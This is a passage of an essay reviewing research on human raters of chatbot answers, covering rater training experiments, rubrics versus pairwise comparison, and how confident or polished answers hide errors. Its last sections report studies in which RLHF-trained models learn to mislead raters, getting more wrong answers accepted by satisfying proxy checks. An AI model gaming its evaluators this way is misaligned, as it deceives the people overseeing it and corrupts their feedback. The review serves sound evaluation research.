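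This doesn't isolate the effect of rater training, because the professionals had years of experience that no vendor could supply in a week. The systems are also old. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), even experts couldn't agree on whether GPT-4's translations or human ones were better.

### Crowds, experts and newer models

Later studies have mostly found the same gap on newer systems, although the results depend heavily on where the raters are recruited. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), raters judged whether summaries of short stories were faithful. MTurk raters called 97% of the summaries faithful, Upwork raters 64%, and the researchers 45%. If the researchers were right, 55 of every 100 summaries had errors, and the MTurk raters could have caught at most three of them. Their false positive rate was therefore at least about 95%, while the Upwork raters' rate could have been as low as 35%.

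*What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024) reported a similar result for medical knowledge. Lay raters checking medical claims had a kappa of 0.24 with one another, and raters with biomedical training had a kappa of 0.22. But the trained group's combined verdicts were closer to those of the researchers' own raters.

Crowd raters can also be too generous as a group. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd and expert ratings of how empathic replies were. The crowd's average scores were higher on 18 of the 21 features measured.

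Stricter screening doesn't always help. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) screened participants, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing an attention check, but only 24% passed the check, compared with 69% on MTurk in 2022. It spent almost £800 and concluded that crowd raters were unsuitable for long texts that call for subjective judgement.

Agreement is a good guide for some tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited through Prolific labelled hate speech on TikTok, and an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers. Individual raters agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.47, but the expert matched the majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the raters were unanimous. Recognising an insult takes ordinary knowledge of the language, which the raters had. Their mistakes were probably more independent than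 shared, so a majority vote could remove many of them.

Some newer projects check for errors as well as agreement. *UniSumEval* (2024) required raters to answer all ten comprehension questions correctly, and later planted irrelevant facts that a careful reader should always reject. The raters for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) studied standard examples and passed a quiz on difficult cases. A second rater then reviewed each label, and five language models judged most of the items. The researchers flagged a label as a possible mistake if any model disagreed with it. This catches a systematic error that the raters share, as long as at least one model doesn't share it.

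## Experiments that changed the training or the instructions

The surest way to separate the effect of training from that of selection is to choose at random who gets trained. By the early 1980s psychologists were doing this with people who rate employees' work. That task resembles judging a chatbot's answers because an employee, like an answer, can be good in one respect and poor in another, and a strong first impression can affect every rating.

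### Teaching people what bad ratings look like

For much of the twentieth century, rater training warned people against common rating errors. Trainers explained the errors, often with examples, and told people to avoid them. One was halo, or giving someone similar marks for every quality because of a general impression. Another was leniency, or marking nearly everyone high.

Rater error training did reduce halo and leniency. But Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, a master's thesis that reviews this research, counts only three studies published before 1981 that checked whether the ratings also became more accurate. None found an improvement. In one, by Bernardin and Pence (1980), people who had been taught about rating errors were less accurate than people with no training.

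Hedge (1982), in *Improving the Accuracy of Performance Evaluations*, tested working supervisors before and after training and likewise found that error training reduced their rating errors but made them less accurate. Two other programmes, one on observing behaviour and one on making decisions, made supervisors more accurate without reducing these errors.

These results are less surprising than they seem, because researchers inferred both errors from patterns in the marks. They measured halo by how similar one person's marks were across qualities, and leniency by how high the marks were on average. But similar or high marks can be accurate, since some people are bad at everything, and a workplace may have mostly good staff because the weak ones left or were never hired.

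For example, one videotape in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) showed a manager who was poor at all five of the skills tested. The table shows the experts' scores on a seven-point scale and the marks of two invented raters.

| Skill | Experts | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the interview | 2.79 | 2 | 2 |
| Establishing rapport | 1.50 | 2 | 4 |
| Resolving conflict | 2.07 | 2 | 1 |
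| Motivating the employee | 2.29 | 2 | 5 |
| Developing the employee | 2.71 | 2 | 2 |
| Average distance from the experts | | 0.47 | 1.56 |

Rater 1 is much closer to the experts than Rater 2, though Rater 1 looks careless and Rater 2 looks discerning. Someone who has just heard a lecture on halo will be tempted to mark like Rater 2. Psychologists call a learned habit of marking in a certain pattern a response set. Trainees may also pick up this habit because they can see what the trainer wants.

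People who judge language-model answers could also learn a response set. If a project manager complains that they choose the longer answer too often, they can choose the shorter one more often without reading either more carefully.

### Teaching people a shared standard

The main alternative is frame-of-reference training, which teaches all raters the same standard. The trainer explains each quality to be rated, describes poor, average and excellent work, has raters score practice cases, and then gives them the correct scores and the reasons.

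Pulakos compared this approach, which she called accuracy training, with error training. She randomly assigned 108 students to four groups of 27, which received accuracy training, error training, a mixture of both, or no training. Each training session lasted about an hour and a half, and all three used the same rating scales and the same two practice videotapes. The students then rated six more tapes of managers talking with a problem employee.

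Borman, an earlier researcher, had made the tapes by writing scripts that showed planned levels of skill and having actors perform them. Fourteen experts studied the scripts and scored the performances. Their scores agreed closely with one another and with the planned levels, so the answer key didn't depend on their opinions alone.

| Training | Average distance from the experts | Correlation with the experts | Average mark minus experts' average |
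|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | +0.27 |
| Rating errors | 1.22 | 0.77 | +0.38 |
| Mixture | 1.06 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Shared standard | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

Training in a shared standard brought students' ratings 0.41 points closer to the experts' than no training did. This is about two standard deviations, a very large effect for 90 minutes of work. Error training brought them 0.11 points closer, about half a standard deviation, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. It did improve the correlation, which measures whether students put the managers in the right order on each skill.

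Error training did not cure leniency, which it had specifically warned about. The students who learned the standard stopped being lenient.

Error training corrected halo but brought individual marks hardly any closer to the experts' scores. In the untrained group, marks for different skills were much more strongly correlated than the experts' scores were. After error training, the correlations were almost exactly as strong as the experts'. The students had learned to vary their marks by about the right amount, often without learning which skills each manager was good at.

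Gains may well be smaller elsewhere. Students used the same scales in training and in the test, and rated the test tapes straight after training. Pulakos had also dropped two of the original seven skills because students in a pilot struggled to tell good performance from bad on them. The standard brought students closer to the experts on three of the remaining five skills, but not on rapport or motivation. Stamoulis reports that Pulakos concluded this kind of training works best when trainers can define good and bad behaviour explicitly. Like rapport, "pleasant to read" is presumably harder to define that way than "gives the correct arrival time".

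Training that combined the shared standard with a discussion of errors did worse than training on the shared standard alone. But Pulakos had to shorten both kinds of training in the combined version to keep the sessions equally long, so the result doesn't prove that talking about errors does harm.

### Why practice matters, and what it has to resemble

Explaining a standard may not be enough to make raters more accurate. Bernardin and Pence also trained a group by discussing what good and bad performance looked like, but without practice or feedback. This group was more accurate than the people who had studied rating errors, but no more accurate than the untrained group. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) separated the parts of frame-of-reference training and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.

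Many of the older comparisons treated their groups unequally. According to Stamoulis, some studies gave practice and feedback only to the group learning the standard. In two of them, that group also had the longest session, in one case 30 minutes against 15. *Rater training* similarly criticizes weak control groups for making it too easy to show an improvement.

Even so, the general result has held up. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results for four kinds of training. Roch, Woehr and colleagues repeated the analysis with over four times as many studies in *Rater training revisited* (2012) and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, though not equally on every measure.

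One of the measures that improved most was the correlation with experts' scores. Critics dislike this measure because it ignores how far a rater's scores are from the experts', so someone who marks everyone exactly two points too high gets a perfect result. This hardly matters for pairwise comparison, because a rater who is equally overgenerous to both answers will still choose the better one.

Training also has to fit the form that people fill in. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (1984), Pulakos randomly assigned 144 students to combinations of three kinds of training and two forms. Students used one form to grade how well a manager had performed and the other to record how many times the manager had done certain things. One kind of training taught standards for grading, and another had students memorise the list of behaviours and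 count them mentally. The control group spent the same time on a role-playing exercise.

Students using the grading form did best after training in standards, but those trained in counting also beat the control group. With the counting form, only training in counting helped. Students also agreed more with one another when their training matched their form. A mismatch between training and task is a plausible reason why the 12 summary raters chosen from 200 applicants did so poorly when they moved from judging single summaries to comparing two.

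The original idea behind frame-of-reference training was that it would mainly help people with unusual standards, because the others would learn nothing new. Stamoulis tested this and confirmed that the training made ratings more accurate, but he didn't find that people with unusual standards gained more. If that holds for language-model answers, developers shouldn't assume that applicants who do well on an entrance test can skip training.

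*Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites a study of essay marking by Weigle in which training did not make markers agree more with one another, though she argued that it can make each marker more consistent.

Developers can learn less from this research about rating factual accuracy than about rating tone or formatting. An organisation largely decides what counts as establishing rapport with an employee, so teaching people its standard also teaches them the right answer. A developer can set the standard for tone or formatting in the same way, but it can't decide what is true. Teaching raters that a false explanation deserves a 1 for accuracy helps only if they notice that it is false. Frame-of-reference training might still help them notice if the feedback explained how someone could have found the error.

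### The same raters, two ways of rating

Two experiments with language-model answers changed how people rated rather than how they were trained. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested the common belief that pairwise comparisons are more reliable than individual scores. They took 720 prompts, each with two answers, from Anthropic's public collection, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data.

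The raters were 33 people taking a graduate computer science course, and they took the same one-hour interactive training session. The researchers left the instructions vague so that raters could decide for themselves what "quality" meant. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. At a different time, they compared the same answers in pairs, choosing one or neither and recording whether their choice was a little or much better. Two people rated each item.

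| Measure of agreement between two raters | Individual scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the full rating | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from individual scores by checking which answer scored higher. They found no evidence that comparisons produce better data. When they left out the items on which raters differed most, about a tenth of the data, kappa rose to 0.70 or above for both formats. But removing the worst disagreements will make any set of ratings look more consistent.

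When the same person judged the same two answers in both formats, they had the same preference in both only 60% of the time. In 28% of cases they had a preference in one format but not in the other, and in 12% they chose opposite answers. So switching formats changed people's stated preference about as often as asking someone else did, but reversed it less often.

The most disputed items also changed with the format, and only about a quarter were the same across formats. A developer who discards disputed items as too ambiguous would therefore discard mostly different ones depending on how they asked the question.

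Dsouza and Kovatchev also collected ratings from language models. The models agreed with one another more than people did, which the researchers think may reflect shared bias and a lack of diversity. The models' choices correlated moderately with people's, but models and people often disagreed about how much better the chosen answer was.

This experiment had no independently correct answers, so it can't show which format helps raters choose better answers. It also can't show whether the hour of training helped, because everyone took it.

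### Lawyers with and without a rubric

A year later, *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested direct comparison against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an answer. The answers had an intended right order. The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience, who judged legal work written by a language model. Eleven worked at large law firms and volunteered through their firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company.

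The 30 tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey and included drafting questions for jurors and summarising what a client may do between signing and closing a deal. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it. The rubrics awarded points for structure, style and substance, and deducted them for faults such as invented material.

The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate answers, varying qualities such as analytical depth, precision and completeness. They generated 50 versions at each level for every task. Each lawyer worked through the tasks in random order, alternating between comparison tasks, in which they judged all three pairs of answers, and rubric tasks, in which they scored all three answers.

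| Result | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Share favouring the intended better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap in rank correlation looks enormous because the researchers pooled many judgements for each task before calculating it. Pooling can make a modest difference between individual judgements look like the difference between a method that works and one that doesn't. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels for each task. If each lawyer independently favours the intended better answer 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. At 54%, a majority will favour it only about 64% of the time.

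The rubrics did badly partly because the answers usually earned the same points on a given criterion. Yang and colleagues found ties in about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. Removing the penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results.

Length accounts for much of the success of direct comparison. The "excellent" answers were usually longer, so the researchers ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better answer, beyond chance, was associated with its length. If that held for all the comparisons, length would account for 11 of the 16.9 points above chance. Without those points, direct comparison would have picked the better answer about 56% of the time, hardly more often than the rubrics did. But length may have helped the rubrics too, and longer legal work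 can be better because it covers more exceptions.

The time saved is suspicious for the same reason. Three comparisons at 1.9 minutes each take less than six minutes for three answers. At 240 words a minute, a lawyer could read each answer once in that time only if it had fewer than about 480 words, with no time left to think. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some lawyers may have used shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer.

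The intended order is also an unreliable answer key, because the researchers defined quality by what they had told the model to do. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one only 69 times out of 100. An "excellent" answer might discuss more legal issues but get one wrong, and a lawyer who marked it down for that would count as mistaken.

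I still take seriously the finding that expert-written rubrics did so little to help experts. A possible explanation comes from Pulakos, who asked in 1983 why carefully designed rating forms hadn't improved ratings of job performance. She suggested that people may go on judging in their usual way and fit the result to the form unless they are trained to use its categories. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether practice with each rubric would have helped.

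Rubrics can also record specific errors, which direct comparison doesn't. If a contract summary omits the termination date, a lawyer can mark the omission on a rubric with a line for termination dates, and another lawyer can check it.

### An experiment that would measure training

Neither of these experiments with language-model answers varied the training. A direct test could borrow most of its design from Pulakos. A developer would recruit about 250 applicants, give them all the same short test, and randomly assign them to four groups:

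- training on a style guide;
- training in finding errors, with practice on flawed answers and feedback on how to spot the flaws;
- a mixture of the two;
- an unrelated activity that takes the same time and pays the same.

The developer would then have to include everyone's results, even those of people who did badly in training. If it dropped those results, it would again be measuring the effect of selecting raters.

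Afterwards, everyone would judge the same 60 pairs of answers, on subjects that hadn't come up in training. Someone with no part in the training would have checked every answer against sources or by calculation. Raters would choose the better answer in each pair and also mark each answer as right or wrong. The pairs would need to be of several kinds:

| Pair | What a mistake would suggest |
|---|---|
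| Right answer plain, wrong answer polished | The rater is following polish |
| Right answer polished, wrong answer plain | The rater has learned to distrust polish |
| Both answers right, one better written | The rater sees errors that aren't there |

The last kind guards against a new response set. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and before training a rater accepts 40% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones. After training in finding errors, the rater accepts 20% of the wrong ones but only 70% of the right ones. The false positive rate has halved, but the rater still marks 75% of answers correctly and has only become more likely to reject answers, whether right or wrong.

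An experiment of this size would be affordable. If the average rater judges 70% of pairs correctly and raters' underlying skill varies by 8 percentage points, about 63 people per group, each judging 60 pairs, would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two groups. At five minutes a pair plus 90 minutes of training, each person would work six and a half hours. Paying 252 people $15 an hour would cost about $25,000, roughly a twentieth of the typical smaller purchase of comparisons that Lambert describes. The checked answers would cost extra, but the developer could reuse them as gold questions.

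It would be worth testing the same people again some months later. A 1970s workshop on rating errors still had an effect after six months, but a habit of checking facts may not last that long when raters work under time pressure.

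## Confident and polished answers that hide errors

People are more likely to believe a speaker who sounds sure, and raters react to chatbots in much the same way. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told the same models to answer either confidently or hesitantly. Crowd raters marked fewer factual errors in the confident answers, although the researchers' own check found more.

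### Ten errors and one overall score

The researchers first examined which faults lower an answer's overall score. They collected 900 answers from four models and from the human-written texts in the same datasets. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. One group of raters hired on Prolific marked each of ten kinds of error as present or absent. A different group, also hired on Prolific, scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

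| Error | What it means | What a rater needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unsafe or offensive content | The answer |
| Fluency | Bad grammar or spelling | The answer |
| Scope | The chatbot acts like a person or offers to do things it can't | The answer |
| Repetition | The answer repeats itself | The answer |
| Contradiction | The answer contradicts itself | The answer |
| Refusal | It turns down a reasonable request | The request and the answer |
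| Formatting | It ignores the format or length requested | The request and the answer |
| Relevance | It goes off topic | The request and the answer |
| Inconsistency | It misstates something in the request | The request and the answer |
| Factuality | It is false, whatever the request said | An outside source |

Raters' instructions were to check factuality using Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, 60 pence covers less than three minutes for reading two answers, making up to 20 yes-or-no decisions and looking up any doubtful facts.

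The raters were at least paying attention. When the researchers replaced an answer with one written for a different request, raters scored the replacement lower over 97% of the time.

Agreement ranged from 0.94 for refusals to 0.64 for factual errors on Gwet's AC1, a close relative of the AC2 statistic that Meta used for Llama 2. Hosking and colleagues call this good agreement, but 0.64 means little for an error that most answers don't contain. Suppose each rater chose 15.7% of answers at random and marked them as false. Two such raters would agree on 73.5% of answers, nearly always that nothing was wrong, and

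AC1 = (0.735 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.64

Cohen's kappa for the same marks would be zero. Combining the marks of four of these raters by the study's method would leave about 6.6% of answers marked as false, close to the 6% that the study recorded. The real raters may well have done better than chance, but the agreement figure doesn't show that they did.

To measure how much each error mattered, Hosking and colleagues predicted the second group's overall scores from the first group's error marks:

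overall score ≈ starting score − w₁ × refusal − w₂ × factual error − …

Each error counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so its weight is the number of points it takes off the score. The researchers used Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and so reduces the unimportant ones to zero. Six of the ten errors kept a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less.

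The four errors with no weight each occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, and this method underweights rare errors. With the penalty the researchers chose, and the usual form of the method, an error found in 1% of answers gets no weight unless it lowers the score by more than about a point. The zero weights are therefore not evidence that raters would tolerate harmful advice. But rarity can't explain the low weight of factual errors, because raters marked them about three times as often as refusals.

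A low weight on accuracy could mean that raters don't mind false statements or that they don't notice them. If an error lowers the score by two points when a rater notices it, but only one rater in five does, it lowers the average score by 0.4 points.

The misplaced answers also produced something like the halo effect that psychologists found in ratings of employees. A recipe for sloe gin is just as accurate when it is paired with a request for a news summary, and the instructions told raters to judge truth separately. Raters still marked factual errors and self-contradictions more often in the misplaced answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and then find faults to match it. They suggest, but didn't test, that precise instructions, several examples and training a knowledgeable group of raters could partly reduce this effect, though some ambiguity would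 remain.

### Telling a model to sound sure of itself

In a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to some requests. In some of these, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. In others, they told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. They dropped the human-written texts, added Llama 2 and collected 1,500 answers. As before, one group of raters marked errors and another gave overall scores. A third judged how assertive and complex each answer was.

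An instruction about tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves. They put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own ratings and acknowledge that these weren't strictly unbiased. The table excludes refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Most the crowd could have caught |
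|---|---|---|---|
| Sound hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that every error the crowd marked was real and that the checked answers were typical of the rest. Under these assumptions, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters accept) would be at least 43% for hesitant answers and at least 91% for assertive ones.

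The researchers' percentages come from only 6 wrong answers out of 48, 12 out of 59 and 14 out of 57, which are too few to prove that assertive answers contain more errors. The evidence that the crowd missed errors is much stronger. Even if only 15% of the assertive answers were wrong, about the lowest share that 14 out of 57 makes plausible, the crowd could have caught at most one error in seven.

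Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why raters miss errors in assertive answers. Raters could find inconsistencies by comparing the answer with the request, but they marked them in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 19.3%. They even overlooked repetition, marking it in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. A confident tone seems to make people read less critically. Rater training could plausibly help, since it wouldn't have to teach new facts.

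Besides changing the tone, the instruction to be hesitant raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. One model wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A cleaner test would show raters the same false statement in two tones.

Overall scores also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues caution that they can't tell the direction of influence, because raters may also find good answers more assertive. Their question made the direction harder to determine because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and people are likely to rate persuasive answers highly.

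Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. The models differ in too many ways to attribute this to RLHF, but other researchers have since tested directly whether RLHF makes raters accept more wrong answers.

One result suggests that instructions can change what raters reward. The raters who marked errors also gave overall scores, and their scores reflected the errors more closely than did the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. But these raters could only lower their scores for errors they noticed.

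### Learning ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

Models can also pick up a confident tone without learning more facts. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT answers that people had posted online (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). They had 71 Mechanical Turk raters compare the new models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. Three raters judged the answers to each of 255 prompts, and the majority decided. The raters judged about 70% of the imitations to be as good as ChatGPT's answers or better.

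The researchers were initially surprised by how good the imitations looked. But the largest model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 after it learned to imitate ChatGPT, which scored 31. Training the same model instead on short factual questions and answers raised its score to 27.

By contrast, the training transferred ChatGPT's style almost completely. According to GPT-4, 57% of the model's answers had an authoritative tone before the training and 98% did afterwards, the same share as for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT wrote a list, the imitation model also wrote one 81% of the time, up from 13% before the training.

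One prompt asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning. Both answers gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's was mostly correct. The imitation model claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic, a component that estimates how good a situation is, for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic. A rater would need to know this or look it up, and nothing in the writing would lead them to check.

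This evidence that raters miss errors is indirect. Gudibande and colleagues tested factual accuracy on different questions from those the raters saw, and didn't report how many errors were in the answers they rated. The factual test also required an exact match with the expected answer, so a model that had learned to chat might have lost marks for its wording. Still, the imitation models didn't improve on tests of general knowledge or coding either. The researchers conclude that evaluations increasingly need subject experts and much harder prompts. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't solve the problem, because its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd's.

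### Long answers, many references and unread endings

Academic experience doesn't necessarily protect people from these cues. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics judged anonymous answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat. They tended to reward long, dense and formally structured answers, and to treat many references as a sign of credibility without consistently checking whether those references were relevant or real. Asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the researchers found no matching gain in quality.

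The evaluators also mixed up their criteria. In the first round, they sometimes used the correctness score to judge an answer's depth. When three evaluators marked the same answer about a train journey for relevance, one gave it the lowest mark, one the middle and one the highest.

In the last round, the prompts mentioned things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Le Chat described what the charter had changed. Gemini correctly said the charter didn't exist, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field, which the researchers considered misleading. None of the three evaluators reported the problem with Gemini's answer. This was a milder lapse than believing in the charter, since Gemini had told them it didn't exist.

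Over the first two rounds, the evaluators grew more familiar with the criteria but didn't clearly become more accurate. They never saw one another's judgements, so they practised without calibration. The evidence comes from three people and 23 prompts, and the researchers identified the patterns by reading comments rather than counting missed errors. The findings are therefore more useful for suggesting how raters go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

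A study of how people read suggests another way that long answers can hide mistakes. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Each of the 300 raters judged ten pairs after a short tutorial with two examples and two practice items.

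Raters often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and they skipped an average of about 22 words in the answer they rejected, compared with 16 in the one they chose. They returned to the chosen answer in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last. The researchers think raters may prefer to confirm their choice rather than check that the other answer is worse.

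Suppose a chicken recipe is clear and appetising until its last line, which gives an oven temperature too low to cook the meat. A rater who has already decided the recipe is good may never read that line, even if they know a lot about cooking.

Agreement between raters would not reveal the problem, because raters who agreed had covered about as many of the words (58%) as those who disagreed (57%). Even careful readers pass quickly over words such as "the", so coverage of 100% isn't expected. Agreement was low anyway, with an alpha of 0.25. Raters were more likely to agree if they re-read a passage and less likely to if they went back and forth between the two answers.

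De Langis and colleagues had no verified answers, so they couldn't measure accuracy. The mouse also slowed readers down, which may have made them skip more than usual. They suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer. These would be easy to add to a qualification test, and vendors could also use them during the rating work.

### Trained raters and questions about health

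Raters who don't know the subject can miss errors even when they read carefully. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2026), Hamna, Bhat and colleagues hired 23 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to judge how three language models answered 810 health questions. The raters received training and guidelines, with examples of when to answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also recorded a spoken explanation of every rating.

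Raters only had to judge accuracy by whether the information seemed trustworthy, based on general knowledge. In feedback surveys, they still said accuracy was hard to judge and that they felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. For example, one question came from someone with dengue who had heard that eating papaya leaves would help. A rater can easily tell whether the reply is clear, but needs medical knowledge to tell whether it is right.

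The training did make raters more willing to give critical and balanced feedback, once they understood that they were judging the chatbots and were not being judged themselves.

The researchers chose not to write reference answers, partly because doing so would have taken experts a lot of time and partly because many of the questions had no single right answer. They report that the raters penalised subtle factual errors that language-model judges overlooked. Without reference answers, though, nobody can tell how many errors the raters missed or whether all the ones they marked were real. Hamna and colleagues recommend a separate rubric for experts to judge accuracy and safety, which would divide the work much as Project Lily's guides suggest.

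### When style is a fair guide

Raters aren't necessarily wrong to reward style, because style is part of what makes an answer useful. Someone changing a tyre can follow numbered steps more easily than a paragraph. Health organisations told Hamna and colleagues that patients preferred longer, more reassuring advice, while community health workers wanted short answers.

Good style may also come with good content. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected 795 votes on ten models and a reference model. Voters favoured lists, bold text and longer answers, but their ratings of the ten models also correlated at 0.73 with the models' progress on benchmarks. Adjusting for style narrowed the spread between the models from 365 points to 208, but the correlation remained at 0.72, so the better models still tended to be rated higher.

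*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in votes on Compar:IA, a French site where people compare two chatbots. The estimated advantage of formatting fell from 20.4% to 11.0% when the researchers controlled for length and vocabulary, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting. Model ratings that controlled for all three features correlated at 0.93 with the ordinary ratings.

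However, these findings concern whole models. A model can deserve its high overall rating even if raters vote for some of its wrong answers, and in RLHF the reward model learns from individual comparisons.

The legal experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a good rater from one who follows a cue such as length. The longer answer was the intended better one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so someone who always picked the longer answer would have scored far higher than the lawyers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance.

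In the check by Hosking and colleagues, assertive answers were wrong at least as often as hesitant ones, so confidence was not a sign of accuracy. Factual errors appeared in 18.6% of answers written in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

A cue that works can also stop working when the model changes. Suppose the right answer sounds more confident than the wrong one in 70 of 100 pairs, so a rater who goes by tone gets 70 right. If the developer then trains the model until nearly all its answers sound confident, as happened with the ChatGPT imitations, tone no longer separates right from wrong, and the same rater gets about 50. That rater would still score 70% on gold questions made from the old model's answers, so a vendor would notice the drop only after replacing them with questions made from the current model's checked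 answers.

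## Raters paid for accuracy and misled by trained models

A model trained on raters' choices may also learn which mistakes they fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge answers from the same models before and after RLHF, on tasks with known answers, and paying them more for being right. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but raters accepted far more of their wrong answers afterwards.

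### Ten practice items and a bonus

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. A typical passage has about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. A rater then saw the passage, the question, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined the correct answers.

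The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Raters had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs.

The researchers hired 45 people on Upwork for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, all native English speakers. After each person judged ten practice arguments, the researchers dropped those who did badly, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, who each judged ten practice programs. They kept ten of them after removing anyone who seemed to be copying from ChatGPT or who wrote a faulty test and then blamed the program.

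The practice round selected raters much more than it trained them. It taught people the interface and showed the researchers who was careless, but Wen and colleagues describe no lessons on how a wrong answer can look convincing. Someone guessing would have a 38% chance of getting at least six out of ten right, so some weak raters probably passed.

Raters earned $3 for a correct judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. At three minutes per judgement, that comes to between $30 and $60 an hour, two to four times the median pay in the union's survey of data workers.

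Raters' bonuses for judging programs depended on their confidence. A correct judgement earned $9 from a rater who was 100% sure and $4 from one who was 75% sure. A wrong judgement earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and an unsure rater got $2. A rater who thinks a program has a 60% chance of being correct would earn an average of $5.80 by claiming certainty that it is correct (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1), $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting doubt.

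The researchers wanted to discourage raters from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. The scheme may also have led raters to accept more wrong answers, because "unsure" counted as not accepting. But it was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't easily explain a difference between the two.

### Three stand-ins for a rater

Wen and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with seven billion parameters, and used three different rewards in place of live raters:

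- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people who had judged similar arguments with no time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.
- For programs, a simple rule gave a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests in the set.

The rule for programs came from watching raters in a pilot, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The rule's verdicts correlated with raters' judgements at 0.59, almost as well as two raters' judgements correlated with each other (0.63). Program correctness correlated with raters' judgements at only 0.49. So a model that learned to satisfy the rule was learning to satisfy raters more than to write correct programs.

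### From 41 wrong answers accepted to 65

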